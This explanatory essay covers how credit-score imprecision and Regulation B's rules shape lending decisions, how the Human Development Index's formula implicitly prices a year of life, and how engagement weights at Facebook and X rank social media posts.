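On the 0.5-to-1 scale from the hospital studies, the score performed 7% to 9% worse for minority and low-income applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the difference, even with machine learning and hundreds of facts from each file. This suggests that the main cause was not the use of a single formula that had to fit everybody and could not use race. Differences in the files themselves, such as few accounts, short histories and past defaults, explained about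 half of the gap, and a better formula cannot recover information that a file lacks. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no record of default.

Imprecision changes decisions because a sensible lender gives less weight to an unreliable score and more to the average:

estimate = average + w × (score − average), where w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

Here spread is the standard deviation of true creditworthiness in the group, and error is the standard deviation of the random noise in the score. Suppose two groups both average 650 with a spread of 50, and a lender approves anyone whose estimate is at least 700. One applicant from each group scores 720. If the error is 25 for the first group, w is 0.8 and the first applicant's estimate is 706, so the lender approves the application. If the error is 2.2 times as large for the second group, w is 0.45 and the second applicant's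 estimate is 682, so the lender turns her down. The lender is not allowed to consider her race, but it can see that her credit file is thin.

Noise can also help applicants. An applicant who scores 580 is estimated at 594 in the first group and 618 in the second. A noisy score therefore lowers a group's approval rate when the cutoff is above the group's average and raises it when the cutoff is below.

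Blattner and Nelson estimated the net effect in the real market by modeling a lender who weighs the score against other signals. The factor of 2.2 in the example is their estimate for minority applicants compared with others. To study applicants on the borderline of approval, they used the timing of periodic federal examinations that check whether banks serve their whole community. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, and the additional borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If these borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, the bank's screening works well, and if they default at the same rate, it is useless.

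Blattner and Nelson then found that making the score equally precise for everyone would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. For minority applicants, nearly half of the additional approvals would go to people whom it was inefficient to reject. The calculation holds differences in actual default risk constant and leaves out interest rates, so it describes the harm from imprecision and doesn't predict the effect of any particular reform. It also doesn't capture how a refusal affects later applications. A person refused a loan today has less of a repayment record to show the next lender, which tends to keep their file thin.

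### Choices the law has made

US law limits how an implementer can fill gaps in the specification of a lending model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out detailed rules for applying it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the regulation's current text, covers several choices about weights and missing data that would otherwise look purely technical.

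One rule concerns age. A lender may give points for age if its scoring system is statistically sound, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. Suppose the data support 20 points for people under 30, 35 points for those from 30 to 61 and 28 points for older applicants. The lender must give the older applicants 35 points, although this makes the scorecard less accurate. A lender that uses a separate scorecard for people over 60 is also treated as scoring age, and must make sure that these applicants' age doesn't count against them. This doesn't apply to a separate scorecard for everyone over 30.

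A different rule applies when a lender relies on a loan officer's judgment. The officer must not give weight to age itself, but may use it to interpret another fact. For example, a short time in a job counts less against an applicant who has just left school.

Regulation B is equally specific about income. Suppose an agent finds that people with part-time jobs lose their income more often and multiplies all part-time earnings by 0.8. This might improve the model, but it is illegal. A lender may not discount income because it comes from part-time work, a pension or another retirement benefit. It may consider whether an applicant's income is likely to continue, but it must base this on the applicant's own circumstances, not on group statistics. If the lender hasn't checked some part of this protected income, it must treat that part as reliable, so the law settles how to handle the missing data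 in the applicant's favour.

Two further rules deal with missing information. A lender must not treat applicants differently for declining to state their race or sex, so it cannot add a column recording that the answer is missing, even if the column would make the model more accurate, as such columns did in the research on imputation. An applicant can also ask the lender to consider a loan that was never reported to the credit bureau, if the lender would have considered that kind of loan had the bureau reported it. This can fill a gap in a thin credit file, but it only helps applicants who know they can ask.

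These rules still leave lenders many choices. A lender need not consider income at all, and if it does, it can add up everything the applicant states or verify each source. Regulation B doesn't set the weight of income against payment history, or the cutoff. Its drafters singled out choices where a statistical shortcut that seems reasonable would burden people Congress wanted to protect. An agent that knows these rules can follow them without asking anyone, because they are so precise.

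### When is another model just as good?

For almost 50 years, Regulation B also contained a more general principle, the effects test, for choices that no specific rule covered. A lending practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm and applied the same formula to everyone. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless another method would meet that need "as well" with a less unequal effect. In machine learning, such a method is called a less discriminatory alternative.

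Because of model multiplicity, a lender that searches for a less discriminatory alternative will often find candidates. It is harder to decide whether any of them predicts default as well as the current model.

Upstart, an online lender whose models consider education and employment as well as credit history, spent more than three years on a dispute of this kind. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that the company's use of education data could make loans more expensive for graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to have the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model as an independent monitor. The monitor proposed an alternative model that would reduce the disparity in approvals for Black applicants. The two sides could not agree on how to judge whether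 its accuracy was comparable to the existing model's, and the monitor reported an impasse in its final report in March 2024.

Both sides in such a dispute can have sound statistics. Suppose a lender tests its current model and an alternative on the same 20,000 past loans. The current model gets 10.0% wrong and the alternative 10.2%. Because the loans are only a sample, the current model's error rate is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points either way. The alternative's error rate is well within that range, so a reviewer could call the models comparable.

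A second reviewer looks only at the 300 loans on which the models disagree. The current model predicts 170 of them correctly and the alternative 130. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the models were equally good, so the reviewer concludes that the alternative is less accurate. This second method is better at detecting a real difference because it ignores the loans that both models get right or wrong, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. Someone still has to decide whether 40 more mistakes in 20,000 loans are acceptable in exchange for a smaller gap in approvals, which depends on how serious each mistake is and how many people the gap affects.

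### Who decides inside a lender

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) shows who usually makes that decision. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how US lenders test their models for discrimination. Every regulated lender in the study had a team for this testing. The team could recommend an alternative model, but the business side decided whether to use it and how much accuracy to give up to reduce a disparity.

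Lenders nearly always set this tolerance case by case. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accepted no loss at all. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 on the 0.5-to-1 scale was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, and asked why the same loss was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. This suggests that some lenders set their tolerance to suit the answer they wanted. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a lender accepts gradual decline partly to avoid the cost of retraining, whereas choosing a less accurate model would be deliberate.

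The search for alternatives was often too narrow to find much. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining the model, an approach that several considered outdated. When a model has hundreds of related inputs, it can often reconstruct the missing one from the others. One lender seldom tested its ordinary models, saying that their inputs were standard in the industry and it would not know what to change.

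Another obstacle was organizational. The law also prohibits lenders from basing decisions on race, and many kept racial data away from the people who build models. In some firms, the builders could not see the fairness test results either. An engineer described being told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. One firm gave its builders a tool that estimated disparities but limited how often they could run it, fearing that repeated use would amount to tuning the model by race.

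Outside mortgages, lenders rarely know an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and address. A measured disparity can therefore depend on how race was estimated as well as on the lending model. Lenders mostly tested for disparities by race and sex and gave less attention to other protected characteristics, partly because regulators had not objected.

A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Participants worried more about routine examinations by regulators than about lawsuits. Some wanted regulators to set a numerical tolerance, which would have ended many internal arguments, while others had used the lack of guidance to try better methods. The sample did not include small lenders, and people discussing their employer's compliance may describe it more favorably than it deserves. Black and colleagues note that fair lending laws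 don't cover firms that only sell credit scores, even though those firms decide which files are too thin to score.

### The removal of the effects test

These interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. The agency published the change in April 2026 in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), and it took effect on 21 July. A formula that treats everyone alike on its face is now unlawful under the regulation only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. The specific rules on age and income remain. The CFPB had already stopped looking for disparate impact in its examinations and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

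The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied heavily on a phrase about making housing "unavailable", which refers to the result of an action and not to its motive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. The effects test came from committee reports written when Congress extended the Act in 1976, and the CFPB argues that these reports cannot add what the text leaves out.

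Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had this case in mind. The Senate report named it as a guide for applying the credit law. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, makes this argument in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* and adds that regulators and courts had read the Act as covering disparate impact for 50 years. Opponents also point out that the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act on property loans that has no language about effects.

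The CFPB answers that a neighbouring clause in that section gives property appraisers an exemption that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that the credit law contains nothing similar. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court gave little explanation for its ruling on that section, so it is hard to know how far the ruling extends. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law allows disparate-impact claims. One federal appeals court has held that it does, and others have assumed so without deciding.

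The two sides also disagree about how the test affects lending. The CFPB worries that lenders who fear liability will consider race when they design their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent, or will avoid new methods that could widen access to credit. Critics answered that the agency had given no examples of lenders considering race for this reason. They argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when a complex model makes the decision, and that many harmful practices would go unchallenged without the test. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

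The interviews partly support both sides. Some lenders used racial data to choose among finished models, which is close to what the CFPB fears. But many more were so wary of using race that they stuck to weak methods, and legal pressure was the main reason they looked for alternatives. If participants described their employers accurately, some of this search for alternatives will probably stop where no other law requires it.

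Other laws still require it in many cases. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, and some states have their own rules for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. A borrower can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The legal consequences of choosing a model may now depend on the type of loan and the borrower's state.

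Advocacy groups and lenders are both challenging these arrangements in court. In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance sued to overturn the federal rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers followed on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents them. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, which it says pushes lenders towards choices based on race, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

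## The Human Development Index: how rescaling sets the price of a year of life

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes every step of its Human Development Index, a yearly score that ranks countries on health, education and income. The formula also determines how much extra income makes up for the loss of a year of life in a country's score. UNDP does not state this price in its instructions for calculating the index, but anyone can derive it from them.

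### How UNDP calculates the index

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set fixed lower and upper limits for each measure. Income here means gross national income per person, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Measure | Lower limit | Upper limit | UNDP's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country was below 20 in the 20th century, and 85 is a realistic aim |
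| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years | Societies can exist without schools, and 18 years usually leads to a master's degree |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years | 15 was the projected maximum for 2025 |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Official data miss much of what the poorest economies produce, and income above the top shouldn't raise a country's rank |

UNDP converts each measure to a number between 0 and 1 with the same min-max calculation as in the clinic example, but uses these limits instead of the smallest and largest values in the data. For income, it first takes the natural logarithm of the income figure and both limits, reasoning that each extra dollar adds less to what people can do. On a logarithmic scale, going from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as going from $30,000 to $60,000.

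Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023, which gives a health index of 40.8 / 65 = 0.628. Children could expect 10.4 years of school and adults had averaged 3.2, which become 0.578 and 0.213. The education index is their arithmetic mean, 0.396. An income of $3,806 gives 0.550. The final score is the geometric mean of the three:

(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

Until 2010, UNDP used an arithmetic mean for this last step too, which would give Benin 0.525. It still uses one within education because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are working hard to enrol their children. A country can therefore fully offset a shortfall in either kind of schooling with the other, but it can't fully offset poor health with good schools.

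UNDP still appears to use the same method. Its *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, puts the rise in the global index in 2025 at 0.001, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. India's score reached 0.700, the threshold for UNDP's "high human development" group. *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700* (Bhagatkar, 2026) lists the inputs as a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332. With these inputs, the 2025 formula gives 0.699, which matches the published score after allowing for rounding in the inputs.

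### Deriving the price

Suppose a country gains a year of life expectancy and loses just enough income to leave its index unchanged. Because the formula multiplies the three components, the health index must rise by the same percentage as the income index falls. Write L for life expectancy and I for income. One more year raises the health index by a fraction 1 / (L − 20). Losing a small sum d lowers the income index by a fraction d / (I × ln(I/100)). Setting the two equal gives

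price of a year = I × ln(I/100) / (L − 20)

For a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, the price of a year of life is 1,000 × 2.303 / 40, or about $58 per person. For a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is 60,000 × 6.397 / 60, or about $6,400. The price is 111 times as high in the second country, though its income is only 60 times as high.

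| Formula | $1,000 and 60 years | $60,000 and 80 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, income in plain dollars | $1,152 | $1,152 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean, logarithm of income | $102 | $6,111 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, income in plain dollars | $22.50 | $998 | 44 |
| Geometric mean, logarithm of income (current) | $58 | $6,397 | 111 |
| Current formula, lower income limit of $200 | $40 | $5,704 | 142 |
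| Current formula, lower life expectancy limit of 30 | $77 | $7,676 | 100 |

With plain dollars and an arithmetic mean, a year of life has the same price everywhere, because 65 years on one scale correspond to $74,900 on the other. The logarithm changes that price from a fixed sum to a fixed share of income, about 10%. The geometric mean then multiplies the price by the ratio of the income index to the health index. In the poor country, the ratio is 0.348 / 0.615, which lowers the price from $102 to $58. In the rich country, the two indices are nearly equal, so the price barely changes.

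All four limits on health and income affect the price under an arithmetic mean, but only the two lower limits do under a geometric mean. If UNDP raised the top of the life expectancy scale from 85 to 90, every country's health index would shrink by the same proportion and no ranks would change. This is an advantage of the 2010 formula, since nobody has to defend the exact choice of 85. But the lower limits matter more. UNDP can use historical records to establish that no country had a life expectancy below 20, but not to decide whether 20 is the right place to start counting. Starting at 30 would raise the price of a year by a third in the poor country.

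The formula also sets an implied price for schooling. In Benin, it makes a year of life worth about $340 and an extra year of average adult schooling worth about $1,170, or 31% of income. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) reports that, across countries, the implied values for schooling are many times its economic returns.

### Ravallion's objection

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated the price that the 2010 index implicitly put on an extra year of life in each country. It ranged from $0.51 in Zimbabwe to about $9,000 in the richest countries. By this measure, a Zimbabwean policy that raised income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would have raised the country's score.

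Zimbabwe was an extreme case because its recorded income was barely above the lower limit, where the logarithm brings the income index close to zero. Liberia had the next lowest price, $5.51. Other poor countries also had low prices, even as a share of income (1.7% in Liberia, compared with about 10% in rich countries). The geometric mean, not the new limits alone, caused the fall from the old formula's prices. It lowered the price of a year in all but eight of the 169 countries.

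The formula is also most sensitive where the data are worst. In a country with a life expectancy of 50 and a recorded income of $110 per person, a year of life is worth 35 cents under the current formula. If statisticians then found another $50 per person of farm produce that families grow and eat themselves, then without any change in people's lives, the price would rise to $2.51.

### The reply from the index's authors

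Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi worked on the 2010 index at UNDP and defended it at length in *The HDI 2010* (2011). Rodríguez had already set out the main argument in a blog post, *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He rejects reading the index's trade-offs as the value of a longer life, because the index measures capabilities rather than welfare. Capabilities is the economist Amartya Sen's term for what people are actually able to do and be. Income helps people get food, shelter and clothing but adds little to their capabilities beyond that point, which is why a year of life looks expensive in a rich country.

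The logarithm accounts for much of the gap in the price of a year of life between rich and poor countries. Ravallion found that this price was over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, while income was 460 times as high. If the index used the logarithm of income with an arithmetic mean, the price would be a fixed share of income, so its ratio would also be 460. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the geometric mean and the lower limits, and needs a separate justification.

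Rodríguez defends the geometric mean on the grounds that a country should care more about whatever it has least of, so health should count for more after an HIV epidemic, for example. The formula does have this effect. If life expectancy in the $1,000 country falls from 60 to 50, the price of a year rises from $58 to $77, but this is still below the $102 that an arithmetic mean would give both before and after the epidemic. The geometric mean gives the most weight to whichever component has the lowest index, and in a very poor country that is often income, even when people die young.

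Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP had changed the formula because the old one let countries swap health for income too freely. That was an objection to the old formula's trade-offs, so UNDP could hardly call the new ones irrelevant.

Ravallion preferred an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also gives less credit for each further gain but treats income like the other components, without a logarithm. One simple version rescales each measure, takes the square root and averages the results. It would price a year of life at $161 in the $1,000 country and $1,073 in the $60,000 one. Rodríguez had already objected in his blog post that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for dropping the special treatment of income. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but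 the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings, so a formula chosen for its ranking may be a poor guide to spending.

### Using the index to allocate money

The reply from UNDP's researchers is reasonable as long as people use the index only to describe countries, but it is much weaker if someone uses the index to choose between projects. Suppose a donor tells an AI agent to fund whichever project raises the index more in the $1,000 country. A clinic project would add a year to life expectancy, and an income project would raise income by $80 per person. The agent picks the income project, because the index values a year of life expectancy there at less than $80 of income per person. Under the pre-2010 arithmetic mean with today's limits, it would pick the clinics. The donor has traded health for income at a rate set by the index's formula, whether or not the index was designed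 to measure welfare.

The argument that a dollar does little in rich countries doesn't apply to a choice that involves only health. Suppose the donor can add one year of life expectancy in either the $1,000 country or the $60,000 one, at the same cost and for the same number of people. If their education indices are 0.4 and 0.9, the extra year adds 0.0036 to the poor country's score and 0.0051 to the rich country's, so an agent that maximizes the total gain would help the rich country. With an arithmetic mean, the year would add 0.0051 in either place. Ravallion made the same point about the 2010 formula, noting that it had reduced the weight on longevity itself, especially in poor countries.

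The donor's instruction is also incomplete, because "raises the index more" could mean the larger percentage increase. By that measure the poor country gains more, 0.83% compared with 0.55%. In practice a year of life is probably much cheaper to add where people die of preventable diseases, and this could outweigh the difference in either case. But a donor who cares about health in poor countries would do better to state how much a year of life should count than to use the figure from an index designed for another purpose.

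### What the new mean did to the rankings

UNDP changed several things in 2010, including the education measures, the limits and the definition of income, so comparing the published 2009 and 2010 rankings can't isolate the effect of the new mean. Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi argued that the new mean made Africa look much worse than it should. Rodríguez answered that sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one, so the general picture had not changed. In response, Ravallion held the 2010 data fixed and changed only the mean. Scores fell substantially in countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

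As with the clinics, the geometric mean lowers uneven scores most, so the choice of mean changes ranks mainly among countries with similar totals but different profiles. The country table in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) has several such cases. Türkiye ranks 51st with 0.853 and Kuwait 52nd with 0.852. Kuwait is richer and its people live longer, but its adults average only 7.6 years of school. With an arithmetic mean, Kuwait would score 0.861 and Türkiye 0.854, and they would swap places. Brunei and Kazakhstan tie for 60th. An arithmetic mean would put Brunei 0.011 ahead of Kazakhstan and also above Panama and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which now outrank it.

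In each pair, the geometric mean favors the country with more schooling over the one with more income. Someone who thinks that high incomes cannot make up for short schooling will prefer that result, but more data on Kuwait or Brunei would not show that it is correct.

### Countries with missing data

UNDP prefers to fill gaps in the data so that countries stay in the ranking. When the World Bank has no current income figure for a country, UNDP updates the latest one using growth in gross domestic product, which measures production inside the country. National income also includes what residents earn abroad and leaves out what foreigners earn from the country, so the estimate can be wrong where these flows change quickly. If Benin's income were 10% higher than recorded, its score would rise by 0.004. Half a year more of average adult schooling would add 0.007. Both are larger than the 0.001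 by which the world's score rose in 2025.

Schooling figures come from household surveys and databases of various years. Ten of the 12 countries ranked 51st to 62nd in the 2025 report have a footnote on at least one schooling or income figure. Revisions can also change a country's score more than a year of progress does. India's score for 2023 rose from 0.685 in the 2025 report to 0.692 in the revised series a year later, according to Bhagatkar, while its gain from 2024 to 2025 was 0.001.

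UNDP uses the opposite missing-data rule for a companion index that lowers each country's score to account for inequality. It leaves out countries without enough data on how health, schooling and income are distributed, then recalculates the ordinary ranks among the remaining countries so that both rankings cover the same ones. India ranks ten places lower on the adjusted index than on the ordinary one.

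Within countries, the gaps are larger still. UNDP researchers co-wrote a study that uses AI and satellite images to estimate the index for small areas where local statistics are scarce, as UNDP describes in *HDRO co-authors cutting-edge research using AI and satellite imagery to estimate HDI* (2026). A government that used these results to choose which districts to help would rely on both a model's estimates of the data and the formula's price for a year of life.

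## Social media feeds: how much a comment or an angry reaction counts

A social media company ranks posts every time someone opens its app. It can change its ranking formula at any time and rarely publishes it, whereas UNDP updates its index once a year and publishes the formula. The company's stated goal is usually broad, such as showing people what they find valuable, so its staff have to decide how much a like, a comment or an angry emoji counts towards that goal.

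### From predictions to a ranking

Most large platforms use the same basic method, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. A machine learning model estimates the chance that a particular user will take each of several actions on a post. The program multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

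score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a reply × weight of a reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The model learns the chances from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

Suppose the program has two posts to show a user, and a like has a weight of 0.5. The chances in this table are invented, but the two reply weights are real. Twitter, now X, published the first in 2023 and the second in August 2026.

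| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 13.5 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 40% | 1% | 0.335 | 0.25 |
| A stranger's attack on a politician she supports | 10% | 3% | 0.455 | 0.20 |

The attack ranks above the photo at the higher weight and below it at the lower one. The order changes at a weight of 7.5. More data could improve the 3% estimate of her chance of replying, but it wouldn't show whether an angry reply to a stranger should count for more than a like for a friend.

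### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, internal charts at Facebook showed that engagement (likes, comments and similar activity) was falling. That December, staff quickly drew up a plan to rank posts by a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook launched the metric in early 2018, with different point values for likes, comments and replies to event invitations. Points also depended on how the people involved were connected, since the overhaul was meant to encourage interaction between friends and family.

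According to a report carried by Canal Meio, Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri later said that the goal was to improve people's experience, and that the company had tested several versions and done significant research before the launch. Facebook may well have wanted both better experiences and more activity, but these goals can call for different weights. For example, a long argument between strangers produces many comments even if no one taking part finds it meaningful.

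The company's data scientists worked out the weights from experiments and surveys. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, KEYT reported from an internal document. People cared more about whom they interacted with than how. This was a good reason to give more weight to close friends, but it didn't show how many likes a comment should be worth.

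Facebook had already made one such choice in 2017. It counted each of its five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company reasoned that a reaction signaled a stronger emotional impression than a like, according to Nieman Lab (2021). It also expected posts with many reactions to keep people on the site.

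Some staff objected early, and one warned that the new weight could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The system did not account for the context of a reaction, so "angry" clicks on a violent image or "haha" clicks on a conspiracy theory could help the post spread.

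Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the press coverage for focusing on anger when all five reactions had the same weight. The criticism is fair, because the documents don't show that Facebook set out to reward anger. But the staff member's warning was about the weight's effect, so it applied whatever the company intended. Giving anger the same weight as love is also a judgment about what anger means, just as the equal weights in the clinic ranking were a judgment.

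Publishers soon noticed that different kinds of posts were spreading. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti blamed the new metric, though BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience and had an interest in getting the metric changed.

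Nieman Lab also cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. These patterns fit the staff's warning but can't show how much any one weight contributed. Facebook's ranking used more than 10,000 variables. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the average post scored a few hundred points, but scores could reach a billion or more.

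Facebook eventually reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and overall engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. This weakens the commercial argument for having counted anger at all. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since broadened the feed's stated goal to showing people posts they find valuable, including posts from people they don't know. Like "meaningful" before it, "valuable" does not specify how much a comment or reaction should count.

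### What Twitter and X have published

On 31 March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula for weighing engagement, which counted an angry reply the same as a friendly one. The company released the weights in a separate file from the main code because staff changed them so often. Analysts initially read a reply as worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author responded to as worth 75, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Twitter soon updated the file, and the new version gave a reply a weight of 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

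X later replaced the ranking system with Phoenix, a model similar in design to the company's chatbot, Grok. It released the code in January 2026 but withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X later included the weights in a much larger release, which Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) dates to 13 August. The 2026 figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), and the 2023 weight for a report comes from Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

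| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet or repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Profile click (in 2023, a "good" profile click) | 12 | 0 |
| Reporting the post | about −369 | −234 |

The largest positive weight in the 2026 list is 20, for copying a link to the post. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will take that action. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link adds 0.02. Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) described copying a link as worth 40 times as much as a like, which is misleading because it leaves out these chances.

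The same mistake produced a popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects this claim by walking through the code. According to a code comment beside the weights, they reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect, so an outsider can't tell from the weight of 20 alone how much X values a copied link. The 2023 and 2026 weights are also hard to compare because they multiply predictions from different models.

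X also adjusts a post's score after adding it up. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which would lower the score of the stranger's post in the example from 0.20 to 0.15. When one author has several posts in the same batch, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. These multipliers affect how much of a feed comes from strangers and prolific posters, but they are not in the list of weights.

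In July 2026, X also began to boost posts between people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that friends had been appearing too rarely in replies, which made the replies feel "like a battleground", according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). The published code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts from mutual followers, so a predicted reply counts 20 instead of 5. The holiday photo's score would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, even though the user is unlikely to reply to it.

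X has also changed how it treats reading time. Narayanan noted that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently didn't count time spent looking at a post, and approved, because people often stare at things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, outlined plans to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that people read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X has not explained how much these predictions will count relative to likes and replies.

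In a report quoted by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's product chief, Keith Coleman, said that outsiders can now run some of the ranking systems. The August release added the weights, filters and model configuration, but X did not mention the model's training data in its description of the release. Mohsen Foroughifar, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had told Engadget after the January release that these data matter because a model trained on biased data can remain biased whatever else its designers take into account.

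Publishing code also doesn't prove that a company runs it. In July, Musk promised to let outside reviewers check that the live system matches the public version, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Even if the two match exactly, measuring what a weight does to people's feeds over time takes experiments, because users respond to what they see and the model learns from their responses.

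### What the weights do to a feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. The engagement ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen.

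The researchers also examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted to see. It reduced angry, partisan and hostile posts but may have favoured posts that agreed with the user's own views. Someone who wants both less anger and more exposure to opposing opinions would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The comparison with a chronological feed doesn't isolate the effect of the reply weight, because a chronological feed discards every prediction. Users' opinions of a set of posts also can't show how months of a different ranking would affect them.

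In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at replies. They recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024. The participants filled in a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

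Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, while replies often went to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to influence later recommendations disproportionately, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and the researchers don't know why. The study was observational, so it can't show that the reply weight caused the mismatch.

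The two-post example illustrates the proposed mechanism. Suppose the user argues with several strangers, and the model raises its estimate of the chance that she will reply to the attack from 3% to 6%. With a reply weight of 5 and the discount for strangers, the attack scores 0.26 and ranks above the photo, which scores 0.25. A lower weight slows this process but doesn't stop it. With the bonus for friends, the photo scores 0.40 and ranks first again.

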